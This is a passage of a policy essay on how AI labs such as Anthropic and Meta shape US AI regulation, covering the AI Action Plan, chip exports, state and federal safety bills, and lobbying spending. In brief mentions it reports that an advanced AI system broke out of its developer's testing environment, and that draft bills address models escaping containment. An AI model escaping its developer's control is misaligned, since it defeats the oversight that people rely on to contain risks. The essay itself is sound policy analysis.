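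But a specific item can have several sources. PBS's *The environmental consequences of Big Tech's push to ease regulations* describes the nationwide permit as a request from Meta and the Data Center Coalition, a trade group. In an undated statement, the EPA said it was considering such a permit and that its head had just met data centre developers and AI executives at the White House. If these contacts mean officials had a 50% chance of including the permit without Meta's letter, the probability that the letter was responsible falls to 33%. The industry as a whole might still have been responsible, and Meta might have made the same request in a meeting.

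Meta also got less from its letter than Dinesh's account suggests. He counts the nationwide permit and a streamlined process under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act as two recommendations that appear in the plan. But a nationwide permit is itself a streamlined Section 404 process, and the plan has only one item on it, an instruction to agencies to explore whether such a permit is needed. The item does add that any permit should cover sites large enough for a modern AI data centre and should not require companies to notify regulators before building.

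Meta may have been the most important advocate of open models, but Dinesh's evidence doesn't prove it. He infers that Meta heavily influenced the plan on this issue because no other top AI company discussed it. Anthropic did discuss it, as a risk. It warned in its letter that R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download, would answer most questions about making biological weapons. Dinesh also examined only seven companies' letters out of more than 10,000 comments, so he can't rule out that others asked for the same thing as Meta.

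The plan's text doesn't support some of Dinesh's matches. To show that officials shared Anthropic's concern about national security tests, he quotes a line about publishing "evaluations of frontier models from the People's Republic of China". But those evaluations are about "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", which is a different subject. He doesn't use a much closer match later in the plan, in its section on national security risks.

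He also says that by restricting funding for states with burdensome rules, the plan "functionally" enacts federal preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. This overstates what the plan does. It tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award discretionary funding, where existing law allows, and adds that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. A state could still keep its law by giving up the money, which the override OpenAI wanted would not have allowed.

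Dinesh's most consequential error concerns export controls. He notes that Google, OpenAI and Meta all argued against strict controls and that the plan strengthens enforcement, and concludes that national security concerns can override the industry's wishes. He leaves out Anthropic, which had asked for stricter controls, more money to enforce them, and more intelligence work to support them. If Anthropic is included, the industry was divided and the plan gave one side part of what it wanted.

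It is doubtful that the other three even lost. Google objected to the Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips some of them could buy. OpenAI wanted more countries in the top tier, and Meta wanted an exemption for open-source models. Wanting controls to cover less is compatible with enforcing them firmly. In May 2025, two months before the plan came out, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. Google and OpenAI had therefore already won something that doesn't show up in a comparison with the plan, while Anthropic, which had wanted one of the rule's limits tightened, had lost.

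These problems come from how Dinesh chose his cases. He started from sections of the plan and looked for companies that had asked for something similar, a method that finds successes easily but refusals only by accident. It would be better to list every request in every letter, use documents written before the letters to judge which requests officials already favoured, and only then check the plan. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* traces the plan to statements such as Trump's 26 March letter to his science adviser, but that letter came 11 days after the comment period closed, so it can't show what officials wanted before the labs wrote.

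Citations wouldn't help much either, because OpenAI's letter carries a notice that the government may reuse its contents in the plan without attribution.

### What Meta's success shows

Meta had no safety reputation comparable to Anthropic's, and the Future of Life Institute graded it much lower. Yet the plan includes Meta's requests for support for open models and the possible water permit, two of the more distinctive requests that any lab made. So officials were willing to take up specific proposals from a lab that they didn't regard as a leader on safety.

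One would expect this if officials already wanted the result. An administration that wants American data centres built quickly doesn't need to know whether Meta is careful with its models before it considers a permit. The same goes for open models, which the plan presents as a way to make American technology the global standard. In terms of the earlier worked example, officials were already close to certain that these measures were good, so more trust in the lab could hardly have changed their minds.

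Meta's record does not show that a safety reputation is useless. A safety reputation should help most when officials can't check a lab's claims about the dangers of its models, and neither of Meta's requests relied on claims of that kind. Meta also differed from Anthropic in size, lobbying and political ties. A fairer test would compare two labs with different reputations making the same unwelcome request, but the plan contains no such comparison.

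On the day the plan came out in July, Trump signed three related executive orders. IAPP's *AI in every home* points out that these orders, unlike the plan, bind federal agencies. One of them required the Army Corps of Engineers to review the nationwide permits it issues and develop a new one if needed, according to the environmental lawyers' group ACOEL (2025).

The existing nationwide permits could cover a data centre only if it affected no more than half an acre of protected waters and the builder gave notice first. In September Senator Adam Schiff (2025), a California Democrat, objected in a letter to the agencies that Congress had meant the quick route for projects with minimal effects, and that large data centres would use it to escape public scrutiny.

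The Army Corps of Engineers renewed its nationwide permits for another five years in December 2025. Five months later, *Energy, AI groups call for expanding streamlined water permits* (Willson, 2026) reported that data-centre lobbyists were still pressing the Corps to use them more widely. A favourable administration had put the industry's idea into a presidential plan within months, but turning it into the permit the industry wanted was taking longer.

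### Selling chips to China

Chip exports come closer to testing whether a lab can persuade officials who want something else. In a March 2025 letter, Anthropic asked the government to stop sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to be legal to sell in China. Anthropic conceded that Nvidia had better chips than the H20 for the first stage of training. But the chip was very good at generating text, and recent training methods generate huge quantities of it.

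The next month the administration did restrict the H20. DeepSeek's recent progress had alarmed many officials, so they had their own reasons to act. Anyone judging Anthropic's influence in May would have counted the restriction as a success, but the administration lifted it in July, the same month it published the plan.

Ball told Statecraft that the plan deliberately dealt only with enforcing whatever controls existed, and did not specify what they should be. This helped make the plan acceptable to people who disagreed about sales, and it is why much of Anthropic's language on enforcement appeared in a plan from an administration that was about to sell more chips. Ball thought there was a legitimate case for selling some. The argument was that if Chinese companies depended on American chips, China would be slower to build a chip industry that could later undercut American firms. But he said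 such a strategy would need clear limits on how good the chips could be and how many China could buy.

In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had become close to Trump. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

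Anthropic kept arguing for tighter controls, and by spring 2026 it could cite Mythos as evidence of the stakes. Officials took the model seriously enough to set up a testing programme, but they did not stop the chip sales. Testing could be voluntary and required little of the administration, whereas stopping the sales would have meant abandoning a policy the president had chosen and disappointing a company whose argument he had accepted.

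At the end of October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed someone close to Huang, a former executive of an Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset. The customer already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Huang resigned, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its members. Lau and colleagues report that, because of the affair, members of both parties united behind stricter controls and hoped to attach them to the annual defence bill.

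One of the proposals, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. The Commerce Department had meanwhile issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. By the start of December, Congress had not passed the restrictions.

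Anthropic had been giving roughly the same advice for 20 months while the government restricted a chip, lifted the restriction, approved a better chip and then moved back towards restriction. Neither the advice nor the company's reputation can explain those changes by itself. The scandal gave members of Congress a reason to act that Anthropic could not have supplied, and the midterm elections that month gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January.

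The earlier advice could still have had value. Bills on chip exports were available when members suddenly wanted them, and a lab that had helped prepare the arguments or the text could have affected what went into the defence bill. Hall and Deardorff describe this kind of help, though its value would have depended on events outside the lab's control. Crediting Anthropic with it would require evidence of what its staff gave congressional offices, and when.

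Anthropic's advice could also fit well with what one part of the government wanted and badly with what another did. Some Republicans in Congress opposed the White House on this question, and the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records. For most of this period, the officials whom the advice suited were not the ones deciding on export licences.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

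Most of the labs had the White House on their side on state AI laws but still lost in Congress. OpenAI had warned in its March letter that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies down and help China, Verdict reported. Amazon and Google asked for a federal override, and Microsoft complained that companies were spending money on compliance instead of innovation. In the following months, Republicans in Congress went beyond seeking a federal standard and tried to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without first passing federal rules to replace them.

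Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Enough senators of both parties also opposed it that a compromise between Republicans Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn failed. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a larger bill.

The opposition was less solid than the margin suggests. Only one senator voted to keep the moratorium, so some of its supporters must have voted to remove it, presumably because it was going to fail anyway. Anthropic's opposition may have helped some senators answer the claim that the whole industry needed the measure, but it is hard to credit the company with the result. Opponents had plenty of other reasons, and the final vote would have been just as lopsided without any one company.

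Before he joined the government, Ball had said in interviews that a moratorium would be bad politics and bad policy. On the podcast with Frazier and Rozenshtein, he described a Republican coalition in which some people wanted very little regulation, while others distrusted large technology companies and worried about what their products did to children. The version before Congress had a long list of exceptions, but in his view it "just didn't quite seem right to a lot of people". The companies' request suited the Republicans who wanted little regulation, but enough members of Congress shared the other group's concerns to block it.

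The status quo also worked against the companies, because states could already pass AI laws and opponents of the moratorium only had to prevent a change. The moratorium failed, roughly as Baumgartner and colleagues would predict, even though the companies asking for it included some of the richest in the world.

The Action Plan came out three weeks after the vote, and its provisions on federal funding were much milder. Ball said they were aimed at the most heavily regulatory state bills and had nothing to do with laws on deepfakes, for example. Trump called for a single national framework when he announced the plan, so the labs' preference became his declared position. But he also said the country would have rules, which Ball took to mean that companies could not expect Congress to override state laws in return for just publishing some documents about their models.

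By November 2026 the proposed deal had moved further from what the companies had asked for. Lau and colleagues cite a *Politico* report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, an advanced AI bill she had written with a Republican colleague. Her new version would override state laws weaker than the federal one but leave stricter ones in force. The companies that complained about a patchwork of state laws in 2025 had mostly been worried about the stricter ones.

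## What a lab's support is worth to the sponsor of a bill

A legislator who sponsors an AI safety bill has to answer the charge that it will harm the industry. Support from a company the bill would regulate helps a great deal, and the company can ask for changes to the text in return. This gives a lab some influence over sponsors who don't share its aims, because they may accept an amendment they dislike if it helps the rest of the bill pass.

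### The price of an endorsement

Suppose a bill would be worth 100 points to its sponsor if it passed, and it has a 30% chance of passing, so its expected value is 30 points. If a lab's support would raise that chance to 40%, the sponsor should be willing to give up provisions worth up to 25 points to get it, since a 40% chance of 75 points is also worth 30. If the support would raise the chance only to 33%, she should give up no more than about 9 points. The more a lab's support improves a bill's chances, the larger the concessions the lab can ask for in return.

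A safety reputation doesn't always make a lab's support worth more to a bill's sponsor. A legislator who worries about harm to industry learns more when the support comes from a company that usually objects to regulation. Suppose the legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that the bill would seriously harm AI companies. Anthropic, which often favours regulation, might support 80% of harmless bills and 50% of harmful ones, so its support would lower the estimate only to 38%. Meta might support 30% of harmless bills and 3% of harmful ones, so its support would lower the estimate to 9%.

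Meta's support wouldn't reassure a legislator who fears that a bill is too weak, but Anthropic's might. Support from a lab with a reputation for safety is therefore most useful to a sponsor who has already weakened a bill to please industry, because it can make the bill look adequate to colleagues who won't read it.

### California's SB 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans. The version before the legislature in July 2024 would have let the attorney general sue a developer that neglected these duties, even if no one had yet been harmed.

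That month Anthropic wrote to the legislature offering its support if the bill changed. In the letter, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, Anthropic asked for "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". It wanted the law to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, rather than have the state decide which precautions they should take against catastrophes that were "still hypothetical".

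One argument for this was that few state officials in 2024 could have judged a lab's precautions. But liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A company worth $20 billion would lose everything in a $20 billion disaster and could lose no more in a $500 billion one, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. The request would also have spared Anthropic some lawsuits, and the letter alone can't show which reason mattered more to the company.

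In August Wiener accepted several of the amendments. Under the amended bill, the attorney general could no longer seek penalties for poor precautions alone, although a court could still order a company to stop something imminently dangerous. The amendments also removed a planned state agency. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks, but that Anthropic was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while xAI's owner, Elon Musk, supported it. The legislature passed it, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how risky their uses were.

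Wiener made real concessions and got a lukewarm letter in return. The amendments are still better evidence that Anthropic's advice carries weight than any of its matches with the AI Action Plan, because Wiener changed his own text soon after Anthropic asked. Other companies had complained about the same provisions, though, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit.

It is also unclear how much Anthropic's reputation for safety contributed. Wiener needed a major lab's support, and in July Anthropic was the one offering it, with conditions. A lab without that reputation might have obtained similar terms by making the same offer.

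### The state laws that passed

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was much less demanding. It required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and exposed them to fines if they broke their published commitments. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, before the final vote, writing that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow".

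Anthropic's statement that the bill required what companies already did was useful to its sponsor, because the companies could hardly claim that such a law would ruin them. For the same reason, Anthropic gave up little by endorsing the bill. Anthropic also commended Governor Newsom along with Wiener, which gave Newsom some political cover. He had vetoed the previous bill and had not yet signed this one, but he signed it later that month.

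The two bills were too different to show that a full endorsement succeeded where a lukewarm letter had failed. Newsom had also commissioned an expert report after the veto, and Wiener used its recommendations. The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, found that the most demanding state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A modest bill is easier for a governor to sign and for a lab to endorse, so endorsements and signatures would tend to go together even if endorsements had no effect.

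New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, another law on the safety of frontier models, in June 2025. Anthropic's Jack Clark then complained publicly that the act's definition of a safety incident was too broad and its 72-hour reporting deadline too short. He also warned that fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations could endanger smaller companies. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, reminded him in reply how often Anthropic had stressed the urgency of the problem.

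Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in December. It brought the law closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, but kept the 72-hour deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it. Clark got the change he wanted on fines but not on the deadline. Every company covered by the law wanted lower fines, so the cut is weak evidence of Anthropic's own influence.

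PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic has since split from other large technology companies over a stronger bill before the Massachusetts senate. The bill would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months to look for catastrophic risks.

### What a federal sponsor can offer

A sponsor in Congress, unlike a state legislator, can offer to preempt state AI laws. Most of the labs and many Republicans want preemption, so including it in a bill can win support for safety duties that would fail on their own. The disagreement is over how strong those duties must be to justify preemption.

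OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules in early June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised it for specifying preemption in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors the rules would depend on.

Eight days later Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test for the same four kinds of catastrophic risk as in Amodei's essay that month. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents to the government within 15 days.

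Each developer would also have to hire an evaluator with no financial interest in the company, who would see the unredacted risk report and publish a review of it. Anthropic warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the least demanding evaluator, and suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to labs at random.

The framework was less definite about who could stop a dangerous model. It described an agency that could fine developers, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. It then listed ways to limit the agency's power, such as requiring it to go to court first, and left policymakers to combine them.

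Anthropic held that Congress should override state AI laws only if it passed a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and only on the subjects that regime covered. The year before, it had angered White House staff by lobbying members of Congress against the moratorium on state AI laws, according to Albergotti (2025) in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*. Amodei had argued that a moratorium without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state nor national rules, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

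### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan faced considerable pushback over the override, Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times Anthropic's figure. Its heaviest duties would fall on developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. Commerce could revoke the licence if, for example, the verifier lost its independence from the industry.

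The Commerce Department would write the detailed requirements through notice and comment. Officials could then adapt the requirements as AI changes, but labs would also get another chance to influence them. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if training comes to need less computing power, a dangerous model might fall outside the law. Anthropic anticipated this problem in its framework and suggested eventually basing the threshold on what models can do.

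According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the bill would give the commerce secretary emergency power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

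In return, states could no longer impose new requirements on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as examples of the statutes this clause targets.

The sponsors did not visibly rely on a lab's support to defend the bill. Their announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), quotes six members of Congress and no company. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, answered the charge that the bill would harm industry by pointing out that it applied only to a handful of companies and left start-ups alone. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited that week's news that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment. A sponsor with co-sponsors from both parties, a narrow bill and a frightening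 incident in the news has less need to make concessions to win a lab's endorsement.

### The leaked draft

Anthropic had been showing congressional offices its own bill, and *Politico* published the confidential draft on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

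| | Anthropic's framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Leaked draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | An agency, directly or only through a court | The commerce secretary, with a hearing and court review afterwards | A federal court in Washington, if Commerce asks |
| Who qualifies as an evaluator | Independent evaluators, perhaps with a licence | Organisations licensed by Commerce | Those that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
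| What happens to state laws | They stand unless federal law is at least as strong | States lose power over transparency, audits and incident reports | Much the same, and states also lose the power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
| Can Commerce write new rules | The framework allows for it | Yes | Almost never |

Much of the early criticism concerned the thresholds. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could not act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. This is true, but the objection also applies to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same two figures, and to the California law Anthropic took them from. It is a reason to change all three texts, but it doesn't explain why safety advocates preferred the FRONTIER Act.

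Advocates had better reasons to object to the sections on evaluators and courts. Labs could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act also lets developers hire their own verifiers, but the verifiers need a licence, which can be revoked. Without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price", Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wrote in a comment quoted by Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Anthropic had warned about this kind of evaluator shopping in June.

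Under the draft, Commerce would have to persuade a judge to block a model, and the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. Hashim reports that the judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running. Because the draft kept states from suspending models, Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

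The draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some ways. Hashim says it has good provisions on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Bullock thought it gave evaluators better access to information, and he called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other labs had offered. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him complaining that a new bill should have gone further because political support for safety had grown since July.

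In its June framework, Anthropic described both strong and weak ways to stop a model, but its draft used a weak one. The draft also left out licences for evaluators, which Anthropic had suggested looking into. But it kept the override of state laws, which Anthropic had offered in June only in exchange for a strong federal regime.

Members of Congress who wanted a light law could have used Anthropic's reputation to defend one like its draft. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks, which a weak draft could have influenced, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Within days of the leak, however, people with their own reputations in AI safety had objected to the text. Anthropic's name could not reassure many legislators once Encode and LawAI were publicly calling the draft weaker than the existing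 bill.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded over the following days. He said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In a longer statement, which Mowshowitz reproduced, he said the revision would make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down its models.

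Cimino also wrote that the draft overrode state laws because some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass a law that didn't constrain regulation at the state or federal level. In other words, Anthropic was offering those members preemption to get their votes for federal safety rules. That is an ordinary bargain, but it doesn't explain why the company conceded so much before negotiations began. Mowshowitz objected that a draft like this becomes the starting point, so any compromise will be weaker still.

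Cimino conceded less on other points. He defended going to court as a safeguard against abuse, but accepted that the standard must not be so high that nobody could use the power. He offered to reconsider the thresholds and promised proposals on evaluators. He also noted that the draft already responded to the summer's incidents, since a court could halt a lab's internal use of a model and labs would have to report a model that broke out and reached outside systems. Mowshowitz agreed that the power over internal use was a big improvement on earlier rules.

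### Guarding against the executive

In the most serious defence of the draft, Bullock argued that its two weakest parts, on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, were also the ones that a president hostile to a particular AI company could most easily abuse. Someone who cared about safety but distrusted the executive branch might therefore weaken those parts. Anthropic had reason to worry about such abuse, because the Commerce Department's June directive had taken two of its models off the market for nearly three weeks.

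The disagreement depends on how often officials would use the power for good reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wrongly suspending a model costs the public $5 billion in lost use, while waiting for a court before stopping a dangerous one costs $20 billion on average. Suspending before a court rules is then better if more than 20% of suspensions are justified. A government that mostly used the power to punish companies it disliked might fall below 20%.

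Mowshowitz in effect answers that $20 billion is far too low, because a mistake with frontier AI could be impossible to undo. At $500 billion, suspending first would be better even if only one suspension in a hundred were justified. He also thought that an official procedure, which a company could quickly challenge, would be better than what happened in June. LawAI concluded from that episode that Congress urgently needed to pass a framework for the national security risks of advanced AI.

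The draft might not have protected Anthropic well anyway. Cimino wrote that it left export controls and other national security powers in place. The Commerce Department had used export controls in June, and a hostile administration could presumably do so again. The FRONTIER Act could also leave a company exposed under a provisional order for more than twice as long as the June suspension lasted. But it sets deadlines, requires written reasons and puts the burden of proof on the secretary. Congress could tighten these protections without requiring Commerce to win in court before it acts.

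Anthropic's fear of abuse was reasonable, but a limit on the government's power to stop models also suited its business.

### The November principles

On 30 November Amodei published a five-part outline of possible legislation. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block those that posed an unacceptable risk. Evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.

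The last two parts concerned the speed of AI development. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models. Amodei also proposed controlling the pace of the whole industry, either by capping the computing power companies could spend on AI research or by blocking models whose safeguards were too weak for their abilities. He preferred blocking, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026), because it gives companies a direct reason to make models safer.

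The outline reversed the October draft on two of the most disputed points. The government could block a model without waiting for an imminent catastrophe, and federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, as the Greek outlet Infocom reported. Companies would not gain protection from lawsuits by complying with the new rules.

Anthropic also said it had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and planned to try a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for AI research. The delay is a real sacrifice in a close race. The trial wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wanted Congress to impose. That is understandable for a company acting alone, but it means Anthropic is giving up less.

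The essay appeared only six weeks after the leak. The criticism may have changed Anthropic's position, or Amodei may never have shared the draft's priorities. The midterm elections had also changed what Congress might accept. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that the Democratic victories and public concern had made safety legislation more likely.

A stronger majority also makes a lab's endorsement worth less. In the earlier example, the sponsor would give up as much as 25 points to raise her bill's chances from 30% to 40%. If the election had already raised them to 60%, she should give up only about 14 points to raise them to 70%. But Trump could still veto a bill, so sponsors may need Republican votes that a lab could help win.

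In the first response from Congress, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams (2026). He and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress had created federal rules. An endorsement from Anthropic would be of little use to sponsors like these, since they want to stop what the company is trying to build.

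Other members had reacted similarly to Amodei's September essay. Representative Ro Khanna said it didn't go "nearly far enough" and called for a ban on self-improving AI. Representative Ted Lieu thanked Amodei for his leadership and asked whether he could certify that Anthropic was able to turn its models off (The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) quotes both). Neither treated the company's proposal as the limit of what Congress could ask for. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that each now plans a bill on the point he raised.

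Bullock praised the November essay but said that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill, and that the bill contained none of the essay's sensible ideas. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong legislation. As a test, he proposed that someone write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it.

Wiener, who won a House seat in November, is a likely sponsor of AI legislation and already knows how the company bargains. His agenda for Congress includes independently verified safety standards, with fines for companies that violate them.

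## Lobbying money, contacts and elections

Labs also seek influence by hiring lobbyists, giving to political committees and funding groups that speak to officials on their behalf. None of this requires a reputation for safety. If this spending worked well enough, a lab could use it to make up for a weak reputation, and the labs' budgets would explain more of the government's policy decisions than their safety records do.

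### What the companies spend on lobbyists

Organisations that lobby the federal government have to report their spending every quarter under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. These are the reported amounts, in millions of dollars:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | about 24.3 | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Alphabet (Google) | about 14.9 | 16.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 | – |
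| Microsoft | about 10.3 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 | – |
| Anthropic | about 0.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI | about 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| X | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |

Most of the numbers come from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Its *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* gives the 2025 totals, and its *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives the spring figures. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a critic of the industry, reprinted Issue One's first-quarter count. Anthropic's 2025 total comes from Quartz (2026). Meta's third-quarter figure is from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and the other two figures for that quarter are from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

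The 2024 amounts are calculated from the percentage changes that Issue One gives, except for Anthropic's. Anthropic's amount is the $2.71 million that TechCrunch (2025) reported for OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller AI company Cohere together, minus OpenAI's and Cohere's shares. Issue One counted Elon Musk's social network X but gave no separate figure for xAI.

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) reports that Amazon spent $17.9 million on lobbying in 2025 and Alphabet spent $13.1 million. The Alphabet figure is $3.5 million below Issue One's, probably because the two sources treat Alphabet's subsidiaries differently.

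Anthropic's lobbying spending more than quadrupled in 2025 and overtook OpenAI's. But in the first nine months of 2026, Meta spent over three times as much as Anthropic and five times as much as OpenAI.

These totals exaggerate the difference in spending on AI policy, because Meta and Google also lobby on privacy, advertising and much else. Dinesh counted the bills each company lobbied on in 2024 and checked which had AI or a related word in the title. All nine of OpenAI's bills and all four of Anthropic's did, compared with 11 of Meta's 43, 22 of Google's 103, 30 of Microsoft's 126 and 7 of Amazon's 108. If the companies had divided their 2025 budgets in the same proportions, Meta would have spent about $6.7 million on AI, Google $3.6 million, Microsoft $2.4 million and Amazon $1.2 million. OpenAI and Anthropic would have spent about $3 million each, less than Meta and Google but more than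 Microsoft and Amazon.

This is only a rough correction, because companies don't spend equally on every bill, and a defence or chip bill can matter a lot to an AI company without mentioning AI in its title. But it suggests that only Meta badly outspends Anthropic and OpenAI on AI lobbying.

### What a filing leaves out

In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported its $1.56 million in lobbying spending as a single sum, not broken down by issue. It named seven lobbyists and a long list of topics, including export controls, a children's online safety bill, the Pentagon's policy on acceptable uses of AI, and the Census Bureau's budget. For most topics the entry reads "matters related to", so a reader can't tell what the company asked for. The filing doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted a given bill to pass or how many meetings it held, and it lists contacts only as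 the House, the Senate and the White House Office.

The law counts an employee as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the time they spend working for the client. A chief executive who calls the president or a cabinet secretary therefore usually doesn't appear in lobbying filings, though that call may matter more than a month of visits by the company's lobbyists.

Trade associations lobby for their members too. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that the US Chamber of Commerce had 91 people lobbying on AI in 2025, more than Microsoft (63), Meta (55) or Amazon (48). A member company can benefit from an association's lobbying without reporting those lobbyists as its own.

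Gifts and campaign money are missing as well. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) suggested that super PACs and corporate donations to projects such as Trump's White House ballroom may go further than traditional lobbying, because the White House had largely dictated AI policy. (A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it doesn't give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.)

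Even the spending totals are inexact. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, put the third-quarter lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million, but the three companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Those differences make the companies hard to compare, but they don't explain why POGO's total is higher than the sum of the filings.

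### Whether the spending bought favour

Anthropic spent $1.1 million on lobbying in the last quarter of 2025, while openly clashing with the administration over regulation, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. It spent nearly twice that the following spring, and in June the Commerce Department forced its newest models off the market.

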